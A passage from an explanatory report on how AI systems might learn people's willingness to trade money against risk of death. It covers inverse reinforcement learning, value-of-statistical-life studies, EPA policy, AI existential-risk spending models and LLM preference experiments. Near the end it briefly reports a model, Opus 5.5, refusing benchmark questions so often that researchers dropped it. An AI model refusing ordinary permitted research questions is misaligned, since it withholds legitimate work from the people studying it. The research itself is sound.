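| Learner's assumption | Reward obtained, average over all biases | Reward obtained, overconfident person | Actions predicted, overconfident person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose optimally | 67% | 88% | 62% |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 71% | 60% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 82% | 62% |
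| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 86% | 87% | 64% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, with no such starting point | 3% | 3% | 73% |

The learner with no starting point for its model of how the person plans predicted actions best but recovered almost nothing of what the person wanted. Without that starting point, the network could fit the behaviour using almost any rewards. Mindermann and Armstrong describe this problem, and here it occurred in an actual learning system.

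Learning the planner worked much better when Shah and colleagues either provided some known rewards or assumed that people were close to optimal. But neither assumption comes from the behaviour, and either could be wrong about Tom. The neural networks used to learn the planner also did worse than an exact planner when the simulated person was optimal, recovering about 87% of the reward instead of 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, although better networks might reduce it.

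### People who are still learning

Tom's behaviour might also change as he gains experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from someone who starts out making poor choices and improves. They first assume only that the person's average shortfall from the best available choice approaches zero over time. The observer can then find out which action the person prefers, but not by how much. Someone who always fastens his belt may think it vital, or he may be indifferent and have settled into a habit, and his record would be the same in both cases.

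The observer can recover more if the person's estimates of the rewards improve steadily and he keeps making Boltzmann-type errors. The observer can then infer how much better the person thinks one action is than another from how often he chooses each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that counting these choices recovers the reward function, up to a constant, as long as the person tries every action often enough.

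Their model assumes that people see the reward of each action they take. This is reasonable for someone finding out which films he likes, but Tom gets almost no feedback about his seat belt. At 0.05 micromort a trip, leaving it off causes one expected death in 20 million trips. A driver who has never crashed has little reason to correct a false belief about the risk. Observing Tom for longer might show that his habit was stable without showing that he was well informed.

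Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine evidence from several imperfect people who share a reward function. Their method requires a stated limit on how far each person's behaviour might fall short of the best. The behaviour and the limit together rule out some reward functions, and each additional person can rule out more.

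Suppose we state that leaving the belt off costs Tom at most 20 cents a trip by his own standards. Let v be the value in dollars that he places on avoiding one micromort. The belt is worth 0.05v to him and costs ten cents of bother, so

0.05v − 0.10 ≤ 0.20

and v is at most $6. Another driver has the same preferences and finds the belt equally bothersome, but wears it on safer trips where it removes only 0.02 micromort. If we allow her an error of at most two cents, v is at least $4. The two drivers together give a range of $4 to $6. If we had allowed Tom an error of 40 cents, the upper limit would have been $10.

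The method does not need a detailed model of why people make mistakes, which helps when we cannot tell misjudgement from forgetting. But the width of the range depends on the allowances, and we cannot work out what they should be from Tom's driving record. If they are too small, they can exclude the true reward function. Kim and colleagues also note that the remaining set can include useless answers, such as a reward function that values every action equally.

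### Deciding what counts as a mistake

People routinely judge that someone has made a mistake, and they often agree with each other. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share normative assumptions. One plausible assumption is that choices made with better information are better evidence of what a person wants. If Tom starts wearing his seat belt when he learns that it removes 0.05 micromorts of risk rather than 0.005, we would normally conclude that he had misjudged the danger.

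But the same facts can be described in more than one way. Tom could read in a leaflet that the belt removes 0.05 micromort on each trip, or that over 40,000 trips it would lower his chance of dying by about 1 in 500. Both are accurate, and he might ignore the first but buckle up after reading the second. The assumption about better information does not determine which choice to count.

Another option is to count only the choices Tom endorses on reflection. At home he may sincerely regret driving without a belt, and we would then be inclined to treat his behaviour in the car as a lapse. But his regret is also behaviour, and the learner has to assume that he means what he says and that his calmer judgement is the better one. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's gambles. Some changed their minds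 after reading an argument for one side, so what Tom endorses may depend on whose arguments he hears.

A learner can also go wrong by giving priority to what people would choose after more experience. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that someone who had tried heroin would act as though he wanted it. The learner might then conclude that people who avoid heroin are making a mistake. To reject that conclusion, we have to decide which experiences improve a person's judgement and which damage it.

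In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious approach, which ranks a person's options by his choices without trying to recover a hidden reward function. They separate the options from the conditions in which he chooses, such as the wording of a leaflet or the presence of a chime. They call one option unambiguously better for him than another if, under all the conditions that count, he never chooses the second when the first is available. If his choice depends on the conditions, they leave the two unranked.

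Suppose that after reading the leaflet about single trips, Tom would wear the belt only if it bothered him by less than five cents. After reading the one about 40,000 trips, he would put up with as much as 50 cents of bother. Bernheim and Rangel's method would rank a belt with three cents of bother as unambiguously better than no belt, and one with 60 cents as unambiguously worse. It does not rank his actual belt, which bothers him by ten cents. His value for one micromort could be anything from $1 to $10.

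This approach takes Tom's choices at face value, so it would never imply that he secretly wants to be hurt. But for the same reason, if he left the belt off under every condition that counted, it would imply that he was better off without it, even if he had never understood the danger.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow analysts to exclude choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. These visitors have plainly looked the wrong way, so nobody infers that they want to be run over. If we knew that Tom believed the belt removed only 0.005 micromort, we could exclude the choices he made on that basis.

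Excluding those choices would not settle which leaflet to use, since Tom understood both and both were true. The range would still be $1 to $10 a micromort, or $100 to $1,000 for the road worker's 100 micromorts. The road-planning agent therefore could not tell from Tom's choices whether to spend $750 of drivers' time on closing the lane.

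## Do individual choices add up to a society's tolerance?

Even if an AI system correctly identified every person's price for risk, it would still have to combine those prices. It could not take the combined figure directly from wages, because people who take dangerous jobs are not a random sample.

Suppose half of a country's workers would each require $500 a year to accept an added 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and the other half would require $1,500. The two groups' VSLs are $5 million and $15 million, which average $10 million. If only a fifth of jobs carry the risk, employers can fill them all from the first group at $500. A wage study that measured this premium perfectly would report a VSL of $5 million, half the true average. The estimate is low because people who mind a danger least tend to end up in the jobs that involve it, an effect called sorting.

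If 60% of jobs carried the risk, employers would also have to attract some of the second group. If they paid everyone in those jobs the same, the premium would rise to $1,500 and the estimated VSL to $15 million, although nobody's preferences had changed. The premium depends on the last worker employers need to attract, and in this example no worker has the average VSL.

When risky jobs are scarce, the pay of people in safe jobs shows only that they would want more than $500 to take a risky one. To find out how much more, researchers have to ask them or observe them in other settings. Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick reviewed recent American studies and found that surveys, and studies of what people do to protect themselves, reflect a wider range of demographic groups than the EPA's current VSL does.

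Sorting creates a dilemma for the road-planning agent. The worker beside the open lane has chosen a dangerous job, so he probably belongs to the first group and would accept the extra 100 micromorts for $500. If closing the lane costs drivers $750 in time, the agent would leave it open if it used his price and close it if it used the population's average of $1,000. Using his price respects his preferences only if someone pays him for the extra risk.

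Preferences can also be combined by majority vote instead of by averaging, which can give a different result. Suppose a safety rule would remove a 1 in 10,000 risk from everyone at a cost of $800 each, and this time 60% of people value the reduction at $500 and 40% at $1,500. The average is $900, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test, but it would lose a referendum by 60 to 40.

### Attitudes and means

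The expected-utility model implies that people may accept less money for a risk because they have lower incomes, not because they have a different attitude to risk. Ana, the invented worker with $1 million, would want $1,000 to take a 1 in 10,000 risk. Someone with the same utility function and $100,000 would take it for $100. A learner that compared their choices might infer that the poorer person cared a tenth as much about her life.

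The learner could try to correct for this by estimating what each person would accept if everyone had the same income. That requires a model of how the VSL changes with income, and people with different incomes may also differ in their beliefs, alternatives and attitudes to risk. Observing the same people before and after a pay rise would help, if nothing else about their lives changed.

Whether a government should make such a correction is a separate question. Residents of a poor town might each be willing to pay $500 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk from their water, while residents of a rich town would pay $1,500. If a filter costs $1,000 per resident and each town pays for its own, there is a good case for using separate values. A common value of $10 million would just about justify the filter in both towns, but it would force people in the poor town to spend $1,000 on something worth $500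 to them. They might prefer to spend the money on food or rent.

Separate values look much worse when someone else decides where the danger goes. Suppose a waste incinerator would cause two deaths in a poor town or one in a rich town. A planner who valued each death at $5 million in the poor town and $15 million in the rich one would compare losses of $10 million and $15 million and choose the poor town. That would accept an extra death, quite possibly without compensating the residents for the danger.

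Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, observes that wealth limits willingness to pay, and that a cost-benefit analyst takes the existing distribution of wealth as given. Many people think public spending on health and safety should not depend on the wealth of those it protects. The legal scholar Gregory Keating goes further in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018), arguing that a society owes its members the conditions they need to lead decent and independent lives before it satisfies ordinary wants, and that physical safety is a strong candidate for one of those conditions.

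A common value seems better for the incinerator, and separate values seem better for the filters that residents buy themselves. But the choice depends on who pays and who decides, and an estimate of what people would accept includes neither fact.

### Can we read a tolerance from public decisions?

Governments make decisions for everyone, so perhaps a learner could study laws and budgets instead of individual choices. If a society had one price for saving a life, it would adopt every measure that cost less per life saved and reject every measure that cost more. The boundary between adopted and rejected measures would reveal the price.

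Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected estimates of the net cost per year of life saved for 587 American measures, from medical treatment to pollution controls. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

| Type of measure | Median cost per life-year |
|---|---|
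| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxins | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

In a follow-up study, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that the country could save another 60,200 lives a year by moving the same money to more cost-effective measures. Graham called the existing pattern "statistical murder". The pattern may not mean, then, that Americans were about 150 times more willing to spend money on controlling toxins than on medicine.

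However, the list of 587 included measures that nobody had carried out. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) found that nine of the ten most expensive measures controlled toxins, and that regulators had implemented none of those nine. Regulators had never proposed the most expensive one, which would have controlled chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year. These measures are better evidence of what the government refused to spend than of what it was willing to spend.

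The same problem affects the estimate of 60,200 lives. Heinzerling counted 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study and found that EPA had implemented only 11. If nobody was spending money on the others, there was none to move elsewhere. Tengs replied that experts had reported some use of toxin controls even where no rule required them. Heinzerling found this implausible, since companies rarely adopt such expensive measures voluntarily.

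The spread has other causes. A pollution control may prevent illness and protect wildlife, but the analysis counted only deaths, so it attributed the whole cost to saving lives. Counting life-years favours measures that protect the young. The analysts behind such figures also disagreed about what they were measuring. Graham and Vaupel (1981) found 24 earlier policy studies that put a money value on lives, and 15 of them used the earnings that people would lose by dying, which doesn't measure how much risk anyone would accept.

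To infer a price, a learner needs to know which options the government rejected as well as which it adopted. Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, had this information for EPA's decision to ban asbestos in some products but not in others. Their method closely resembles inverse reinforcement learning with a noisy regulator in place of a noisy driver. They assumed that EPA bans asbestos in a product if

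a × M − b × C + u > 0

where M is the number of cancer cases the ban would avoid, C is its cost in millions of dollars, and u covers everything else, such as politics. The ratio a/b is the most EPA would spend to avoid one case. Across 31 products, a was 4.85 and b was 0.099, which gives about $49 million in 1989 dollars. The model correctly predicted 87% of the decisions.

Wage studies at the time put the VSL at about $5 million. Van Houtven and Cropper accepted that people might pay more to avoid an involuntary risk, but found it hard to believe that people would pay an extra $44 million. They also estimated values for workers and consumers separately. EPA seemed to value avoiding a worker's cancer at $71 million and a consumer's at $34 million, but the estimates were too imprecise to show a clear difference.

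It is also unclear whose tolerance the $49 million represents. A federal appeals court overturned the ban, partly because it thought the costs were too high for the benefits. The judges were as much a part of American government as the officials they overruled, and their decision implies a lower figure.

Another ruling had the opposite effect and raised the price. Reason's *The Price of Life* (1994) describes related work by Cropper and Van Houtven on toxic air pollutants. Regulations before 1987 cost an estimated $15 million per life saved. After a court required tighter controls, avoiding one cancer case cost $194 million. If these figures reflected the public's preferences, the court's reading of a statute would have made Americans 13 times more averse to pollution.

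### EPA stops valuing cleaner air in dollars

In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Fine particles, or PM2.5, measure less than 2.5 micrometres across and can cause heart attacks and early death. EPA made the change in its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines. It expected the rule to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by only 15 to 296 tons in 2032, but The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the same language would accompany every proposal from the agency's air office.

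EPA (2026) argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". To value cleaner air, analysts must estimate how emissions spread, how many people breathe them, how many die as a result and what a lower risk of death is worth. EPA especially criticised a shortcut that assigns an average benefit to each ton of pollution, wherever it comes from. It also questioned whether to count benefits in places where the air already meets national standards. It said it would keep estimating emissions and would resume putting money values on the benefits when it had enough confidence in the modelling.

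Bryan Hubbell, who led the development of EPA's software for estimating these benefits, and the economist Alan Krupnick answered these arguments in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026). They point out that EPA had reported ranges and tested alternative assumptions for decades, and that expert panels had repeatedly supported its methods. Those panels also found that the evidence supports a straight-line relationship between particles and deaths with no safe threshold, so reducing particles should save lives even where the air already meets the standard. Hubbell and Krupnick add that the costs of regulation are uncertain too, yet EPA still gave those in dollars.

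Robinson argues in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* that leaving out an uncertain benefit encourages people to treat it as zero. A range of $500 million to $1 billion is more useful than no figure. An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not monetising the health impacts "DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" them. The critics' argument about uncertainty is stronger, because EPA could have avoided false precision by giving a wide range, which would have kept the benefits in the comparison.

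A learner should not read the missing figure as a zero, which would imply that Americans had stopped minding deaths from air pollution in a single month. EPA's stated reason concerned how well it could measure the benefits, not how much people value them. The law did not change either. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm advisory, explains that presidential orders require these cost-benefit analyses, whereas the Clean Air Act mostly requires EPA to set limits without weighing costs against the money value of health.

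In 2024 EPA lowered the legal limit for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9, and a federal appeals court upheld the stricter limit in June 2026, according to Steven Jones (2026), in *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*. Within the same six months, one part of the government stopped valuing the benefits of cleaner air in dollars and another upheld the stricter limit.

We cannot infer from that limit how much Americans will pay to save a life. Robinson cites EPA estimates that it would cost about $590 million in 2032 and prevent at least 2,000 deaths, or at most $295,000 a death. That figure could be read as a lower bound on what Americans will pay if officials had judged the deaths prevented to be worth the cost, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider costs when it sets these limits.

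A learner would also have found no consensus. Gardenswartz (2026) reports in *EPA power plant emissions rollback challenged by former officials in both parties* that in September a former Republican head of EPA called the agency's repeal of climate rules for power plants a threat to public health. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which still used the kind of valuation that EPA had dropped, estimated the air-pollution harm from repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

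A policy change can follow a real change in what the public wants, and voters choose the president who appoints the head of EPA. But they choose between whole programmes, and probably few were thinking about the valuation of fine particles. The New York University law professor Richard Revesz told NPR, in a report carried by the Boston broadcaster GBH, that rollbacks now look good only because the analysis leaves out their main consequence. If more rollbacks follow, people will breathe dirtier air, and an AI system that relied on pollution records could wrongly infer from their exposure that they accept the risk.

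### Accepting a risk and imposing one

Starr's comparison of voluntary and involuntary activities suggested that people tolerate less danger when they have not chosen it. Even if they tolerated the same amount either way, one person's choice to accept a risk would not establish that others may impose it on someone else.

One reason is consent. In *Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare*, the philosopher Peter Railton (1990) describes a theory of natural rights, derived from John Locke, in which nobody may cross another person's boundaries without permission. On this view, a government may not let dust and fumes from a new railway drift onto someone's land simply because the line would benefit everyone else. Similarly, a worker who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk for $500 gives permission for himself but not for his neighbour, even if she would have agreed to the same terms.

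Taken strictly, this would rule out almost everything. Every car journey puts strangers in danger, and no driver could get permission from all of them. Any one landowner could also block the railway or hold out for an enormous payment. A Lockean might let the government go ahead and compensate people afterwards at an independently assessed rate. Railton doubts that this fully respects consent, but thinks a workable version of the theory needs something like it. Even this weaker version requires actual payment to the people at risk, so it is not enough to show that somebody else accepted a similar risk for a similar sum.

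The other reason is about welfare and does not depend on rights. In the earlier example, half the population would accept the risk for $500 and half for $1,500. A wage study finds a premium of $500 because the workers who chose the risky jobs were those whom the danger bothered least. If a planner relies on that figure to build a factory that brings each of 10,000 residents $500 and exposes all of them to an added 1 in 10,000 risk, half the residents would break even. The other half would each be worse off by the equivalent of $1,000, a total loss of $5 million.

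The two arguments can lead to different conclusions. If the factory brings each resident $1,200, the first half gain $700 each and the second half lose $300 each. The total gain is $2 million, so someone who cares only about the sum would build it. A Lockean would object unless the losers received another $300 each. Railton notes that the best defence of adding up gains and losses assumes that they fall roughly at random over time, so that most people gain overall. That defence fails if the same neighbourhood gets the factory, the incinerator and the motorway. He recommends that analysts report who gains and who loses as well as the total.

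### From small risks to disasters

Most evidence about the VSL comes from small risks that people face separately. A disaster differs because it may kill many people at once. Linnerooth-Buyer compares three risks to a group of 1,000 people, each of which causes one death on average:

| Risk | What happens | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Each person has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of dying | 63% |
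| B | There is a 1 in 10 chance that everyone faces a 1 in 100 chance of dying | 10% |
| C | There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them die | 0.1% |

Each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in every case. If people care only about their own survival, they will pay the same to remove any of these risks, and a cost-benefit analyst will rank the risks equally. Someone averse to disasters would remove C first, while someone who mainly wanted to reduce the chance of anyone dying would start with A.

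Critics of disaster aversion point out that it can lead to more deaths. Suppose a government can either remove risk C or remove risk A from two separate groups, but not both. If it chooses C, it prevents one expected death instead of two. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues argued in 1988 that decision-makers are morally obliged to save as many lives as possible, which implies treating 100 deaths in one accident as no worse than 100 deaths in separate ones. It does seem wrong to count someone's life for less because he died alone in a car rather than with others.

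Linnerooth-Buyer replies that disaster aversion can mean two different things. People may dislike large numbers of deaths as such, which invites this moral objection. Or they may dislike having a single event decide everyone's fate when no one can influence her own. She thinks the second attitude is easier to defend, although experts often call it irrational. A count of deaths can also leave out other losses. If all 1,000 people live in one village, risk C could destroy the village and everyone who might have looked after the survivors or remembered the dead.

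We can't infer from wages which of these attitudes people have. If two jobs both carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, one from separate falls and the other from an explosion that would kill the whole workforce, a worker who cares only about her own survival will ask for the same pay in both. A worker who asks for more at the plant that could explode may be thinking of her colleagues, or she may dread explosions.

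Analysts have nevertheless used the VSL to value the deaths of everyone on Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about attempts to stop a particle accelerator through the courts, discusses a calculation by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. He valued each life at only $50,000 because the chance that an accelerator would destroy the planet was so small. The article rejects this adjustment and uses $5 million. For about six billion people, that comes to $30 quadrillion, a hundred times as much as Posner's figure would give.

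The standard model, in which the VSL barely changes between small risks, does not support Posner's adjustment, and neither does the Chengdu survey. But nobody could pay $30 quadrillion, and multiplying the VSL by the population treats the end of humanity as six billion unrelated deaths.

### Charles Jones on existential risk from AI

The economist Charles Jones asked how much the United States should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will develop advanced AI anyway, and looks for the share of GDP, a country's total annual output, at which further spending on safety would no longer be worth its cost. His main inputs are:

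| Input | Baseline value |
|---|---|
| Chance of extinction with no spending on safety | 1%, at the end of ten years |
| Share of that chance that spending could remove | Half |
| Effect of spending a full year's GDP | Removes half of the removable part |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption |
| Value of future generations | Zero |

With these inputs, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varied inputs, and optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

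Jones uses the VSL to convert a chance of extinction into money. He multiplies a 1% chance by a VSL of $10 million to get $100,000 per person, which is more than GDP per person of about $85,000. If the VSL is $5 million, the recommended spending falls from 15.8% to 8.3%.

A 1% risk is at least 50 times the average yearly risk in most of the wage studies behind such a figure, so the rate may not hold at that level. For Ana, it nearly does. Multiplying her VSL of $10 million by 1% gives $100,000, and her utility function implies that she would pay about $96,000 to remove that risk. To remove a 20% risk, she would pay about $893,000, while the rate implies $2 million, which is more than she has. Real people may depart from the rate at much smaller risks. If the pattern in the Chengdu answers continued from 3 in 10,000 up to 1%, willingness to pay would rise about fivefold while the risk rose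 33-fold.

Jones's equation also appears to have a units problem, because it compares the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. He values the removable half of the risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs nearly 160% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that half. With all ten years of cost included, optimal spending in the baseline model is zero. It becomes positive at a risk of about 2.4% and reaches roughly 8% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%.

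Large spending could therefore still be justified, but only if the risk is higher than Jones assumes or there is a more effective way to reduce it. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The simulations use the same equation, so their 8.1% average is probably too high for the range of risks he chose.

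Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a conclusion similar to Jones's in a different way. They imagine a benevolent planner who compares a risky AI future with a safe one in which AI raises economic growth to 30% a year. Even at a risk of about 1%, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to be safe. But Growiec and Prettner chose the planner's aversion to risk and concern for the future, so the result does not show that any society holds those attitudes.

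Jones's baseline also leaves out everyone not yet born. In one variation, he adds a single future generation as large as the present one and values each life in it at twice the remaining life of an average American today. This raises his recommendation from 15.8% to 29.5%. If the full ten years of cost were included, adding that generation would raise the recommendation from nothing to about 2.7% of GDP a year, even at a 1% risk. Whether to spend anything in that case depends on how much people care about future generations, which can't be inferred from a worker's danger pay because it compensates her only for the risk to herself.

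## Do language models recover human trade-offs about life and risk?

People reveal what they value in their writing as well as in wages, votes and budgets. Obituaries describe what made a life good, and people on internet forums write about regretting their careers. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of such text before developers fine-tune them with human feedback. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model might learn from this text how people trade money against a longer life, even where nobody has published an estimate.

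Text could supply some of the information that actions leave out. Tom, who drives without a seat belt, may write elsewhere that he hopes to see his grandchildren grow up. A worker who can't afford to refuse a dangerous job can still describe how much she fears it. But people who write about danger, like people who answer surveys, don't have to act on what they say, and some people write far more than others.

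A model could also give plausible answers without having learned any of this. It may repeat a published figure for the value of a statistical life (VSL) from its training data, or it may have learned only that stories about long lives tend to sound happy. Abdel Haq and colleagues cite critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" because the models reproduce patterns in text. A fair test needs human answers that could not have been in the model's training data.

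### Choosing between two lives

Abdel Haq and colleagues started from 28 life stories, which a research assistant had drafted by early November 2022, before language models were widely available. Their sample story, which they left out of the experiment, is about a folk musician from Tennessee who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and dies of meningitis. They varied the details of the 28 stories at random. The main character could die at any age from 60 to 90 and earn up to a third more or less than was typical for the occupation. Some stories also mentioned hardship at work, or good health before the final illness.

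In March and April 2025 the researchers showed pairs of these stories to Americans online and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Excluding people who rushed or seemed to be using AI left 2,907 people and 29,748 choices, which the researchers weighted to resemble the adult population. They then gave the same pairs to a March 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and told it that it was an adult American. It answered once with a single letter and once after reasoning. They collected its answers before publishing the human results, so it cannot have copied them, though it could have drawn on earlier research into what people pay for a longer life.

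| | Another person | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with its own or their own earlier answer | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Estimated share of random answers | 30% | 9% | 6% |
| Estimated rate of inferring the majority's preference | | 86% | 92% |

A correlation of 0.22 means that two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. Its answer was therefore a better predictor of a person's choice than another person's answer was.

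Some of this advantage comes from GPT-5.4 answering more consistently than people do. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later chose the same life only 74% of the time, another sign of how unstable survey answers can be. After allowing for this inconsistency, the researchers estimate that on average 80% of people truly prefer one life in a pair and 20% prefer the other. A guesser who always knew the majority's preference, and answered as consistently as GPT-5.4 does when asked directly, would have a correlation of 0.38 with individual people. GPT-5.4's correlation of 0.33 is 86% of that, which gives the estimate in the table.

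That estimate has a standard error of 12 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 100%. It also assumes that GPT-5.4 picks at random whenever it fails to infer the majority's preference, and so matches the majority by luck on half of those pairs.

### The price of a longer life

To work out how people and GPT-5.4 valued longevity, the researchers estimated how much each difference between two lives affected the choice. Leaving out the other details of the stories, their equation is

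advantage of the first life = a × Δln(income) + b × Δln(age at death)

where Δ is the difference between the two lives. The weight a measures how strongly the choice responds to income, and b how strongly it responds to longevity. The ratio b/a is roughly the percentage of yearly income that someone would give up to live 1% longer. The table sets each human figure to 1.

| | People | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, reasoned |
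|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on income, a | 1 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Weight on longevity, b | 1 | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Value of longevity, b/a | 1 | 1.45 | 2.27 |

Dividing 1.84 by 1.27 gives 1.45, so longevity counts for about 45% more in GPT-5.4's direct answers than in people's. For its reasoned answers, 2.02 divided by 0.89 gives 2.27, or about 127% more. Dividing corrects for random answers, which weaken both weights. If a fifth of people chose at random, a and b would each fall by a fifth, but their ratio would stay the same.

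The 45% gap could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2% to 91%. The interval for the reasoned answers runs from about 39% to 214%, so they almost certainly overvalue longevity. GPT-5.4's direct answers also did better on everything else in the stories, such as family, career and cause of death. When people valued these details more in one story than in another by some percentage of income, the direct answers did so by about the same percentage on average.

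GPT-5.4's reasoned answers predicted people's choices better but gave a worse price for a longer life. This is possible because a model can pick the life people prefer in most pairs even when its price is more than double theirs. Suppose people who earn $100,000 a year would give up $2,000 of it to live nine months longer, which is 1% of a 75-year life. GPT-5.4's reasoned answers would then imply a price of about $4,500. People and GPT-5.4 would both choose the longer life if it paid $1,000 less, and both would reject it if it paid $10,000 less. They would disagree only if it paid between $2,000 and $4,500 less.

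Reasoning may have improved prediction partly by reducing the effect of the order in which the stories appeared. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its order bias was about five times as strong as people's and in the opposite direction. This would have made some answers wrong without distorting the price, because the order was random and the researchers accounted for it. When the model reasoned first, its bias weakened and was in the same direction as people's. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning also helps the model focus on a story's most prominent features. That would help it pick the more attractive life, but weighing years against dollars may depend more on intuition than deliberation.

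Newer or more capable models did not reliably give more accurate values. The older GPT-4o was the least consistent of the models tested, but its value for longevity was only 5% below the human value. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 predicted choices as well as GPT-5.4 did with reasoning, but its value for longevity was 42% too high. GPT-4o mini's was 72% too low. Researchers would need the human survey to tell which models' values were accurate.

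### From a longer life to a smaller risk

Each story states when its main character died, so neither people nor GPT-5.4 had to weigh a probability. The experiment tests how they value longevity, not their attitudes to risk. The human answers were also stated preferences, since nobody had to give up any income.

Turning such a value into a VSL takes further assumptions. Suppose people's choices imply that a year of life is worth $100,000. A 1 in 10,000 risk of losing 40 years takes away 0.004 years on average, which is worth $400, so the VSL is $4 million. GPT-5.4's direct answers would imply $5.8 million and its reasoned answers $9.1 million. If closing the lane costs drivers $750 in time, the road-planning agent would close it only at the $9.1 million VSL, which makes the worker's 100 micromorts worth $910.

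This calculation assumes that a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 40 years is one ten-thousandth as bad as losing them for certain. Many of the Israelis whom Kahneman and Tversky asked to choose between gambles did not treat probabilities that way, and a model may depart from the rule differently. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared people with several models in a gambling task involving coloured boxes. All the models distorted probabilities more than people did, treating likely events as more likely than they were and unlikely events as less likely. If they did the same with risks of death, they would give small risks too little weight, but a game with boxes is weak evidence that they would.

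### A model's own gambles and its guesses about people

Abdel Haq and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to answer as an American, so its answers were in effect predictions of what Americans would choose. Researchers often ask models for their own choices instead, and these can differ from their predictions about people.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured this difference in nine models. They had each model choose between a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, worth ten tokens on average, and a guaranteed number of tokens. They varied the guaranteed amount to find where the model switched from the gamble to the sure payment. Because the amounts rose in steps of one token, a risk-neutral model, which cares only about the average, would switch at about 9.5. A model that switches at a lower amount is more cautious.

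Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 tokens when it played for itself and at 8.0 when it estimated what a human user would prefer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, switched at 9.6 and 7.8. Three other models were also more cautious for a person. But GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5 in both cases, and the remaining three models showed no reliable difference either. The models' choices for themselves therefore don't show that some of them predict more cautious choices for people.

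The researchers did not put the same gamble to people, so it is harder to tell which guess is right. The guesses cannot all be right about the same typical person, because the models' switching points for a human ranged from 7.8 to about 9.6. All the gambles also had even odds, which are very far from a 1 in 10,000 chance of death.

The models also became more risk-averse as the stakes grew. When the average prize rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of it that Claude Sonnet 5 would give up for certainty rose from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's share rose from 0% to about 8%. An estimate from small bets would therefore poorly predict how these models handle large ones, as it did for households choosing insurance.

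Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models increasingly calculate each option's average outcome and choose the option with the higher average, whatever the situation. They had other models read the explanations given for these choices. The share of explanations that never engaged with the situation rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This makes the newer model more predictable, but its choices contain less information about how people respond to danger, except to the extent that people also maximise averages. Claude Opus 5 was an exception that often chose the safer option in realistic situations. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that the researchers left it out of their analysis.

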